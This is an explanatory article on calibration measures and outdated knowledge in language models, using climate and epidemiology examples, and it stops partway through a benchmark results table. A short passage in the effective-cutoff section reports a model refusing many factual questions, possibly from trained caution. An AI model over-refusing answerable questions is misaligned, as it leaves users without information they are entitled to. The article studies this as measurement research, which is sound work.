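# Calibration and outdated knowledge in language models' answers on climate and epidemiology

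## What it means for an answer to be calibrated and current

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A set of answers is calibrated when the confidence attached to them matches how often they are right. An answer is current if it still holds when someone reads it. Both properties matter in climate science and in epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations, because records, estimates and official advice in these fields keep changing after a model's training ends.

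Asked which infectious disease kills the most people worldwide, a model might answer, "COVID-19 is the deadliest infectious disease in the world. It overtook tuberculosis in 2020." That was right in 2022 by the usual way of counting, which compares deaths from single infectious agents. But the World Health Organization (WHO) judged in its *Global Tuberculosis Report 2024* that tuberculosis had "probably returned" to first place in 2023, after three years behind COVID-19. Tuberculosis killed 1.13 million people in 2025 and still ranks first, according to WHO's *10 facts on tuberculosis*. The first sentence of the model's answer is now false and the second is still true, but a reader can't tell which is which from their tone or grammar.

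### Stored knowledge, cutoffs and retrieval

Language models learn by predicting how text continues. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first, the model's guesses are more or less random. Training then makes small adjustments to its weights, the large set of numbers that determines its output, so that "right" or "around" becomes more likely. This process repeats over millions of sentences. According to OpenAI, the finished model keeps only the adjusted weights and no copies of the sentences.

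Stored knowledge, called parametric knowledge in the technical literature, is what a model can answer from its weights without looking anything up. Training sentences that put COVID-19 first and those that put tuberculosis first have all adjusted the same weights, so there is no separate entry for "deadliest infectious disease" that an editor could find, date and replace. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* that storing knowledge this way makes it expensive to update and makes answers difficult to trace to their origin.

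A model's training cutoff is the latest date that its developer says the training data covers. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. For each Claude model, Anthropic publishes both a training cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which its page *Claude Fable 5.1* defines as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates fall in June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and cheaper model, the reliable date is February 2025, although Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says its training data runs to July 2025. Haiku's training data therefore includes some text about the spring of 2025, but perhaps not enough for the model to answer questions about that period well. Tests can also establish a model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it demonstrates knowledge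 of a given kind of fact, and this can differ from any date the developer publishes.

Retrieval is the alternative to answering from the weights. A search program finds the passages in a collection of documents that best match the question and places them before it. The model then predicts its answer from the passages and the question together. Singh and colleagues, for instance, supply five passages per question. Whoever maintains the collection can replace last year's WHO fact sheet with this year's without retraining the model. But the answer now depends on the search. An irrelevant or misleading passage can cause an error that the model would not have made without it, and a search that returns a WHO page from 2022 leads the model back to the outdated answer, COVID-19.

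### Calibration and its measures

Model confidence is a number or phrase expressing how likely the model's own answer is to be correct. It may come from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, or from a prompt that asks for a percentage. A model is calibrated if, at every confidence level p,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses this definition for programs that sort inputs into categories, and adds that no real system meets it perfectly. Researchers measure how far a system departs from it.

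Strictly speaking, calibration is a property of a set of answers, not a single one. A model that is wrong once at 90% confidence may still be perfectly calibrated, since one in ten such answers should be wrong. Calibration also doesn't require much skill. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe a model that states 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader identify the 30% of answers that are wrong.

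The commonest measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into M groups, or bins, by their confidence. In each bin B<sub>m</sub> it compares the share of correct answers, acc, with the average confidence, conf, and then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap is 0.20 in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin, and each bin holds half the answers:

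$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.70 - 0.90| + \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.60 - 0.60| = 0.10$$

The absolute value hides the direction of the error, which here is overconfidence. The result can also depend on the choice of bins. If the model had got 80 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 70 of 100 right at 60%, two bins would again give 0.10, but a single wide bin would give zero because average confidence and overall accuracy would both be 75%.

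The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the confidence p̂<sub>i</sub> of each answer and an outcome y<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squared differences:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so the score penalizes confident errors heavily. The score for the 200 answers above is 0.245.

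AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 200 answers include 130 correct and 70 incorrect ones, which makes 9,100 possible pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 2,800 pairs and lower confidence in 1,800, and the other 4,500 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or about 0.55.

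Changing the confidence figures while leaving the 200 answers alone shows how the measures come apart:

| Confidence on the same 200 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one half, 60% on the other | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 70% on one half, 60% on the other | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 65% on all of them | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |

Lowering the 90% confidence to 70% removes the calibration error but does not improve the ranking, which stays barely better than chance. Giving every answer 65% confidence, the model's overall accuracy, also brings the ECE to zero, but the confidence then no longer helps readers tell which answers to doubt. The Brier score is only slightly worse here as a result. Conversely, a model that gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, even though all of its 98% answers are wrong.

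Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in public use, because it doesn't measure whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. That objection is fair when a reader sees "90%" next to a claim about vaccines, but less so when a system withholds the least confident fifth of its answers, since the system uses only their order. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies confidence before and after a model reasons, reports AUROC together with the ECE and the Brier score because confidence can be right on average and still fail to separate good answers from bad. AUROC also works for labels other than right and wrong. If outdated answers are the positive cases and current ones the negative, it measures how well a score identifies outdated answers.

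All these measures require marking each answer right or wrong against an answer key, which reflects what was known on a particular date. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are right by a 2022 key, its calibration gap is zero. If the facts behind 15 of those 90 have changed by 2026, only 75 are right by a new key, and the gap is 0.15 even though the model hasn't changed. A claim that a model is well calibrated on questions about disease or climate is therefore incomplete without the date of the key.

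### Three kinds of certainty

Model confidence is easy to confuse with scientific confidence, the certainty that experts assign to a finding based on the evidence and their agreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates scientific confidence on a formal scale. Neither kind of confidence shows whether a statement is valid now. Every statement has a validity period, the span of time during which it holds, and that period can end while experts remain just as confident in the original measurement.

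On the question of the warmest year on record, any one of the three can be missing while the other two are present. In early November 2026, nobody knew whether 2026 would take the record from 2024. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, put the chance at 67%, using an average of six global temperature datasets. Three days later, the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service gave about a 20% chance that 2026 would match or pass 2024, as Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) reported. A model that answered that week, "Scientists have not settled whether 2026 will be the warmest year," could rightly have been 97% confident in that description of the science, even though scientific confidence in a new record was low.

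In the same week, solid measurements supported the statement "2024 is the warmest year on record", and no later year had yet displaced 2024. A model trained on little text from 2025 might still have given the statement a probability of only 40%, entirely because of the gap in its training data.

The statement "2023 is the warmest year on record" was correct in January 2024, and a model trained on a lot of text from early 2024 could reasonably give it 95% confidence. It is now out of date because 2024 was warmer, though climate scientists are still just as sure that 2023 was hotter than the years before it.

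Scientific confidence in an answer can also change while the answer stays the same. WHO's 2024 report said that tuberculosis had "probably" returned as the world's leading cause of death from a single infectious agent. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, announced the report without the "probably" in *Tuberculosis resurges as top infectious disease killer* (2024). By March 2026, WHO's fact sheet *Tuberculosis* (2026) also made the claim without qualification. A model may have learned from all three texts. If it answers "probably tuberculosis", the reader can't tell whether "probably" reflects WHO's caution in 2024 or the model's own doubt about its answer. Percentages can be ambiguous in the same way, since "67%" in an answer about 2026 could be Hausfather's estimate for the climate or the model's confidence in its answer.

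### Outdated, fabricated and unsupported

Writers on language models often call any false or baseless output a hallucination. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) defines it as any statement that lacks qualifying language and that an expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. For answers that can become outdated, a term this broad groups together errors with different causes.

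An outdated answer was once correct but no longer is, such as the claim in 2026 that COVID-19 is the deadliest infectious disease. A fabricated answer was never correct and no source supports it, such as a figure of 3.4 million tuberculosis deaths in 2025 attributed to a WHO report that does not exist. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) makes a similar distinction, with separate categories for reliance on obsolete guidelines and for invented sources or guidelines. So does *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), which uses one group of questions to test for outdated knowledge and another to test whether a model makes up a value that a supplied document does not contain.

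A statement is unsupported if the available evidence does not back it, even if it is true. "Tuberculosis will still be the deadliest infectious disease in 2035" may prove correct, but nobody has the evidence to assert it as a fact today. A statement can also cite a real source and still be unsupported. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* gives the example of an answer about who may vote in California that cites a real organisation whose material is not enough to verify the claim. Fabricated answers never have support, whereas an outdated answer may have excellent support from a document of its own time.

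A reader who looks up the WHO report cited for the invented figure will immediately find that the report doesn't exist. Looking up the source for the COVID-19 answer won't reveal a problem, because a 2022 report exists, comes from the right organisation and supports the claim. Only a later document can show that the claim is out of date.

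## How facts change in climate science and epidemiology

The claim that COVID-19 is the deadliest infectious disease became outdated when tuberculosis overtook it again. Many other answers in these fields become outdated without any change in the world, because scientists recalculate an old figure with better methods, late reports fill in an incomplete count, a trial contradicts accepted practice, or a journal retracts a paper. In these cases, the earlier answer may have been the best available at the time but still wrong.

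### Moving quantities and revised estimates

The planet's average temperature changes every year and sometimes falls. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency, compares it with the average for 1850–1900, which stands in for the pre-industrial climate. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reported WMO's latest figures for the excess as 1.46 °C in 2023, 1.55 °C in 2024 and 1.43 °C in 2025, each ±0.13 °C. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) put the first nine months of 2026 at about 1.47 °C. A model that learned the 2024 figure could not have inferred the 2025 figure by assuming that warming continues, because 2025 was cooler.

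A document's date can also mislead, because a newer document may rest on older data. WMO released its update on 9 November 2026, at the opening of the UN climate conference in Türkiye, but the data ended in September and missed the latest effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures. Reuters' *This year set to be one of four hottest on record* (2026) reported from that update that 2026 would rank among the four hottest years. Three days before the update, the EU's Copernicus service had used data through October and called second place the most likely outcome, according to Xinhua. Both statements were correct, since second place is within the top four.

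Estimates of a year's warming can change even after the year ends. In January 2026, WMO put warming in 2025 at 1.44 °C, averaging eight datasets, while the November figure of 1.43 °C averaged nine. The estimate for 2017 changed more. In 2018, the IPCC estimated that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.0 °C as of 2017. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, recalculated that figure with newer methods and data and got 1.12 °C. The new value is within the IPCC's original range of 0.8 to 1.2 °C, so the range held up better than the central estimate.

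Their paper belongs to a yearly series that updates the main figures of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (AR6). Each edition's title gives the last year of its data, and the edition comes out the following June. The previous edition, Forster and colleagues' *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (2025), shows how much of an apparent change can come from revision. AR6 put the rate of human-induced warming at 0.2 °C per decade, and the 2025 edition put it about a third higher, at 0.27 °C. Only 0.01 °C of the difference came from a real increase since 2010–2019. Reporting the rate to two decimal places added 0.03 °C, and new methods and data added another 0.03 °C.

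Counts of cases and deaths change because reports arrive late. Suppose that 1,000 people die of a disease in each of three weeks, and that half of the death reports reach the health agency within a week, 80% within two weeks and 95% within three. At the end of the third week, the agency's table shows 950, 800 and 500 deaths. Deaths seem to be falling, although the same number of people died each week. Epidemiologists correct for this by estimating the missing reports from past delays, a method called nowcasting, but news stories and screenshots preserve the uncorrected counts.

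Some corrections are abrupt. In August 2020, the UK's official COVID-19 death toll fell by more than 5,000 overnight because a new definition counted only people who had died within 28 days of a positive test. Anyone quoting a UK death toll from that summer needs to give the definition as well as the date. In October, Public Health England found that a file-size limit had kept 15,841 positive tests out of the daily case figures for the preceding week or so, and adding them made the next days' totals jump.

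### The remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C

The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit while keeping a given chance of holding warming to a given level. In 2021 AR6 put it at 500 billion tonnes (GtCO₂), counted from the start of 2020, for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5 °C. Forster and colleagues' *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2022* (2023) halved that figure, and it has since fallen to 130. Subtracting emissions from the total fall leaves the part that came from revised estimates:

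| Published | Counted from the start of | Budget (GtCO₂) | Emitted since the start of 2020 | Fall from 500 | Fall not explained by emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (AR6) | 2020 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 250 | 122 | 250 | about 130 |
| 2024 | 2024 | 200 | 164 | 300 | about 140 |
| 2025 | 2025 | 130 | about 200 | 370 | about 170 |
| 2026 | 2026 | 130 | about 250 | 370 | about 120 |

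The budgets published through 2024 are rounded to the nearest 50 and the later ones to the nearest 10, so the last column is approximate. In the 2026 edition, emissions account for about two thirds of the fall and revised estimates for the rest.

Most of the revision came from correcting the estimated effect of aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Burning fossil fuels releases them, so as emissions fall, this cooling fades, which uses up part of the allowed warming. An updated version of the simplified climate model behind the budget gave aerosols a larger role, and that alone lowered the AR6 figure from 500 to 400, not counting new emissions. A newer set of emission scenarios took off about 10 more, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, and higher estimates of past warming took off a few tens. The higher warming estimates are only partly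 a correction, since they also reflect some unexpectedly hot years.

The calculation starts from the warming still allowed. The 2026 edition takes 1.5 °C and subtracts 1.24 °C of past warming, the average for 2016–2025, and 0.10 °C of expected warming from aerosols and gases other than CO₂. It then divides by the warming that each further 1,000 GtCO₂ causes, 0.45 °C. Finally it subtracts 213 GtCO₂ for emissions between the middle and the end of that decade, and 7 for effects such as thawing permafrost:

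$$\frac{1.5 - 1.24 - 0.10}{0.45} \times 1000 - 213 - 7 \approx 136 \text{ GtCO}_2$$

The published budget of 130 GtCO₂ comes from a fuller calculation that uses ranges instead of single values. The published figure in the 2025 edition is also 130, while the corresponding inputs give about 122. These gaps are unsurprising because a 0.01 °C change in estimated warming moves the budget by 22 GtCO₂, or about half a year of global emissions.

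That sensitivity also explains why the budget did not change between 2025 and 2026, even though the world emitted about another 42 GtCO₂. Both calculations used 1.24 °C for past warming, although the second covered a decade ending one year later. The figure stayed the same partly because a new version of a major temperature dataset slightly lowered the historical estimates. The two inputs also may not be quite comparable, since the 2025 edition gives 1.24 °C for observed warming and 1.22 °C for human-induced warming. The allowance for other gases and aerosols also fell, from 0.11 to 0.10 °C.

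A language model can get this question wrong in several ways. It can repeat 500, which is almost four times the current estimate. It can subtract emissions since 2020 from 500, which seems careful but gives 250, still nearly double the current estimate. It can answer 400, which was both the AR6 figure for a 67% chance and the revised figure for a 50% chance. Or it can give the right number with the wrong starting date, so that a reader subtracts a year of emissions twice. This last mistake is easy to make with the 2025 edition, because the caption of its budget table mentions the start of 2024, while the column heading and the text say 2025.

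None of these numbers is precise. The 2026 budget is 80 GtCO₂ for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5 °C, and 30 for an 83% chance. Depending on how much other emissions are cut, the estimates could shift by about 200 GtCO₂ either way, which is more than the whole remaining budget. In 2023, using a different simplified climate model would have given 350 instead of 250. The budget has fallen so much since 2021 that the old figure is unusable, but a language model's answer of "130" without a probability or a starting date implies more precision than the scientists claim.

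### Assessments, indicators and surveillance

The IPCC publishes its main science reports every five to seven years, as CleanTechnica's *How a record high energy imbalance is driving global warming* (2026) notes, and the yearly indicators are meant to fill the gap. In June 2026, Forster and colleagues wrote that the Seventh Assessment was due in around two years, which would be mid-2028. In January 2024, governments set a target of late 2029 for the synthesis report that closes the cycle. Until the new science report appears, "the latest IPCC estimate" of the carbon budget will remain the one from 2021. A model that cites this estimate will give an outdated answer, even though it comes from the most authoritative source in the field.

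A single report can also combine data from different years. The IPCC's synthesis report of March 2023 included observed temperatures through 2022 but still based its estimates of human-induced warming and the carbon budget on data that ended in 2019. The yearly indicators have the same problem to a lesser degree, because their emissions figure for the most recent year starts as a projection and later editions keep revising the figures for earlier years.

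Other sources change much faster. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of global weather, adds each day's data about five days later, and the data become final two to three months after that. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports on influenza every week and revises earlier weeks. Last week's flu count is out of date within days, while the finding that flu peaks in winter in temperate countries has held for generations. A training cutoff six months ago is therefore recent enough for questions about when flu usually peaks, but too old for questions about current counts.

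### Guidance, reversals and retractions

Official advice can change because of new evidence or because circumstances change. In February 2020 US health officials urged the public not to buy masks, partly to save them for hospital staff. On 3 April the CDC began recommending cloth face coverings in public, citing studies showing that people without symptoms could infect others. WHO waited until 5 June to advise governments to encourage the public to wear masks where the virus was spreading widely and distancing was difficult.

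WHO took longer to change its account of how the virus spreads. On 28 March 2020 it declared on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. In April 2021 it acknowledged that people could catch the virus by inhaling particles that linger in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, and by the end of that year it was using the word "airborne". This differs from the change in its advice on masks, which was first given because of a scarcity that later ended. The statement about airborne spread, though official, was wrong when WHO made it.

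A trial can overturn a practice that doctors adopted on good evidence. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of blood sugar control in intensive care. In 2001, a trial of about 1,500 patients in a Belgian surgical unit found that keeping blood sugar at normal levels with insulin reduced deaths, and professional societies took up the practice. In 2009, the NICE-SUGAR trial tested it on about 6,100 patients in several countries. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of those with a looser target. American diabetes specialists relaxed their recommended targets the same year.

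Most outdated treatments are less dangerous than tight blood sugar control in intensive care, which harms patients. Wu and colleagues note that guidelines for people with both HIV and hepatitis C moved from regimens containing the drug ribavirin to newer ones that are safer and more effective. The old regimens worked, so a model that recommends one is giving second-best advice.

Retraction removes support for a claim without settling whether the claim is true. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 hospital patients that linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death from COVID-19. WHO paused its own trial of the drug within days. On 4 June three of the four authors retracted the study because Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, would not release it for independent review. The next day, investigators in the British RECOVERY trial announced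 that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. There was now good evidence that the drug was useless, but the Lancet study no longer supported the claim that it was deadly. A model may have learned from thousands of pages written during the 13 days between publication and retraction.

### How long medical guidance lasts

In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Shekelle and colleagues (2001) measured how quickly medical guidance goes out of date. For 17 guidelines from a US government agency, they asked members of the original panels what had changed and searched the literature for new evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and one case was unclear. They estimated that half of such guidelines are outdated after 5.8 years and a tenth after 3.6 years, and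 advised checking guidelines every three years.

Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, followed 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005 that pooled results from several studies. They looked for new evidence that would change a review's statistical significance, change the size of an effect by at least half, or alter the review's meaning for doctors, for instance by revealing a serious harm. Such evidence had appeared for half of the reviews within 5.5 years and for 15% within a year. For 7%, it already existed on the day of publication.

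Both samples are old and small, and a signal that a review needs updating does not mean its main conclusion is false. The half-lives are a rough guide for established areas of medicine, whereas the COVID-19 advice on masks lasted weeks. The figures still explain why a recent training cutoff offers limited protection. Much of what a model learns about medicine is years older than its cutoff, and some of it was outdated when it first appeared.

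### US vaccine recommendations since 2025

In all these examples, a later document replaces an earlier one, but American vaccine advice has become harder to date because several bodies now issue competing recommendations. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S.* describes the earlier system, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed a vaccine and the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, then advised the CDC on who should get it. That advice also determined insurance coverage. For about three decades, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society for children's doctors, published much the same childhood schedule as the CDC.

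In May 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. The CDC then left the decision on healthy children to parents and their doctors. In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, arguing that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust, and appointed replacements. In August the American Academy of Pediatrics broke with the CDC by recommending a COVID-19 vaccine for every child aged 6 to 23 months, because children that age are at high risk of severe illness.

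In September the new committee recommended against the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox for children under four and postponed a vote on hepatitis B, as Lee (2025) reported in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change*. In December it voted to end the universal recommendation of a hepatitis B dose at birth and leave the decision to parents and doctors if the mother has tested negative. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating all children from 17 to 11. The AAP kept its broader schedule, including the hepatitis B dose for every newborn.

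Federal officials argued that the shorter schedule brought the United States closer to other wealthy countries, especially Denmark, and would help restore trust after vaccination rates had fallen. The AAP replied that no new evidence about safety or effectiveness justified the change, and that Denmark has different disease risks and a different health system. The AAP has the stronger case on the medical question, because differences between national schedules are not evidence that any of the vaccines has become less safe or less useful.

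The American Public Health Association (APHA) and other groups sued over the vaccine schedule and the new committee. A federal judge paused the changes, and the administration appealed in May 2026, according to Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026). In June, ACIP still had too few members to vote, according to CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum*, a companion piece to *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026). In August, President Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and asked parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

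By September, the FDA had approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, but the CDC's work on vaccine recommendations had come to a halt (Stobbe, 2026, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*). Medical societies issued their own advice for the winter (IFLScience, 2026, *Top US Medical Groups Say The CDC Can't Be Trusted*). In July, *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* (Brown, 2026) reported that some pediatricians were already sending parents to other websites, including their own. A parent who asks for "the official recommendation" on hepatitis B at birth can therefore get different answers from the AAP and from a federal page, and the federal answer depends on whether the page dates from before December 2025, from January 2026 or from after the court's ruling.

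## Why trained models keep old answers

A model trained in late 2026 may have learned from a 2024 CDC page that recommends hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, a January 2026 page that leaves the choice to many parents, and news stories about the lawsuit that followed. Its weights don't record which page is in force. Models often give the older answer, even when their training data also contains the newer one.

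### How old text outweighs new text

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, an archive that regularly releases new collections of web pages. A collection from 2023 holds pages that were online in 2023, including some that nobody had edited for years. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that such a collection contains many old versions of Wikipedia articles, dating back to 2016, often as copies on other websites.

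Older findings have also had longer to collect citations, news stories and copies. A review from 2003 has had two decades, while its replacement from 2022 may have had a year. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched Dolma, an openly available training corpus, for the titles of medical reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of trials. The number of mentions per review falls almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest.

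Repetition matters because training rewards a model for predicting text, whatever the text claims. Suppose that 1,000 training sentences state the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C, and that 900 of them give the IPCC's 500 GtCO₂ from 2021 and 100 give the current 130. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If q is the probability it gives to "500", the average penalty is

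$$L(q) = -0.9\,\ln q - 0.1\,\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at q = 0.9. The best possible predictor of these sentences therefore gives the outdated figure nine times out of ten. Real sentences contain clues, such as "AR6" or "as of 2026", that shift the odds, and developers can give recent or reliable sources more weight. Where a question contains no such clue, the frequencies count for a lot.

A model may barely learn a new finding that appears only once or twice in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that if 20% of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least 20% of such facts wrong. A guideline revision from the month before the training cutoff is similar, because little of the training text mentions it. Results on French trivia questions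 fit this account. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models scored best on historical and timeless topics and lower on recent ones, although several larger models still did well on recent topics.

Most sentences also don't indicate when they will become outdated. A page that gives the carbon budget as 500 GtCO₂ has no note that the figure will need replacing in 2023. As a result, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models treat all their training data as if it came from the same time.

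Trained models do pick up some information about the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave 13 models openings such as "In 2019 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs with those of present and future ones. On average, the year in which the past tense stopped being more likely was ten months from the end of the model's training data. But when they asked two early-stage models directly for the current year, the answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, although the training text ran to 2023. Only later training on example conversations brought the stated year up to 2023.

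In 94.6% of cases, a prompt that set a new date changed the year that models stated, but it changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. Adding today's date to a prompt may correct a model's answer to "What year is it?" without changing its other behavior, such as its choice of verb tense.

Training has no step that deletes claims that later research has replaced. Training on an article about the 2009 trial that discredited tight blood sugar control in intensive care makes the model more likely to give the newer advice, but it doesn't remove the effect of eight years of articles in favour of the old practice. The article probably repeats the old claim too, since a correction has to describe what it corrects.

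### Effective cutoffs

Some answers are outdated simply because the model's training text ends too early. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in factory workers called for action. The model cited older, less protective US standards, expressed no doubt, and did not mention that the European Union had made this level its limit in February 2024. Their tests suggest that the model's knowledge ends in October 2023.

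A published cutoff is a poor guide to where knowledge ends, however. Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" in 2024 for the date of the version of a resource that a model matches best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well each model predicted the opening of each version. Their measure was perplexity:

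$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here p is the model's probability for each word or piece of a word, given everything before it. A model that gives each a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the perplexity. The effective cutoff is the month whose versions have the lowest perplexity.

For RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from 2023, that month fell in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. The old versions came from Common Crawl, and developers' deduplication programs had missed them. These programs can miss duplicate articles that differ only in spacing or citation numbers.

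Removing duplicates can even make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, another training set, includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and models trained on it clearly matched Wikipedia as of that month. One of these models, Pythia, also has a version trained without the repeats. That version had an earlier effective cutoff because older copies from the web carried more weight.

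The gap persists in later models. van Adrichem and colleagues applied the same Wikipedia test to Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text runs up to December 2023, and got a date of May 2019. They count this as an error in the method and report that their verb-tense test comes much closer to the end of the training data, missing by 0.85 years on average instead of 2.71. The two tests measure different things, though. Someone who asks a model for a fact needs to know which version of the facts it reproduces best, and the Wikipedia test comes closer to measuring that. However, its articles stop in April 2023, so it could not have returned a later date.

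Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Pęzik and colleagues therefore asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, graded the answers from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the average score dropped. xAI's Grok-4 scored about 1.7 until late 2024, then dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, dropped from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024, one month before its stated cutoff. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, about ten months before its stated cutoff. When asked for its cutoff, it answered September 2021.

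Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a double drop may reflect separate phases of training. But they found first drops only a week apart, in late February 2023, for models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Moonshot. Four unrelated training schedules are unlikely to match so closely, so the cause may be the questions or a source of web text that the companies share. Refusals also make the drops harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of questions about events before its first drop and 47% of those about the following 22 months, and some of its refusals may reflect trained caution instead of missing knowledge.

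*FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, defines a separate cutoff for each task as the last month in which a model's tendency to recall outcomes exceeds a set threshold. By the same logic, a model could have one effective cutoff for flu statistics and another for vaccine schedules.

### Successive guidelines: TempoMed-Bench

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) present TempoMed-Bench, the most direct test of old and new medical advice, in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They started with 23,195 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, that were either labelled as guidelines or had "guideline" in the title. They used a language model to discard papers not issued by a professional society and link the rest to earlier guidelines from the same society on the same topic, which produced 3,411 chains of successive versions.

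Where the full text of both versions of a guideline was available, one model extracted recommendations that had changed in substance, and a second checked that both versions addressed the same patients and the same decision. This left 721 changes. For example, the Korean obesity society's 2024 guideline requires doctors to confirm excess body fat with a waist measurement or a direct test as well as body mass index.

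Each change became a multiple-choice question about an imaginary patient that names the guideline and its year. One option follows the newer version, one follows the older version, two are plausible but match neither, and the last is "I don't know". Guan and colleagues asked each question three times with the options in different orders, which gave these results:

| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Either wrong option | "I don't know" | Invalid reply |
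|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
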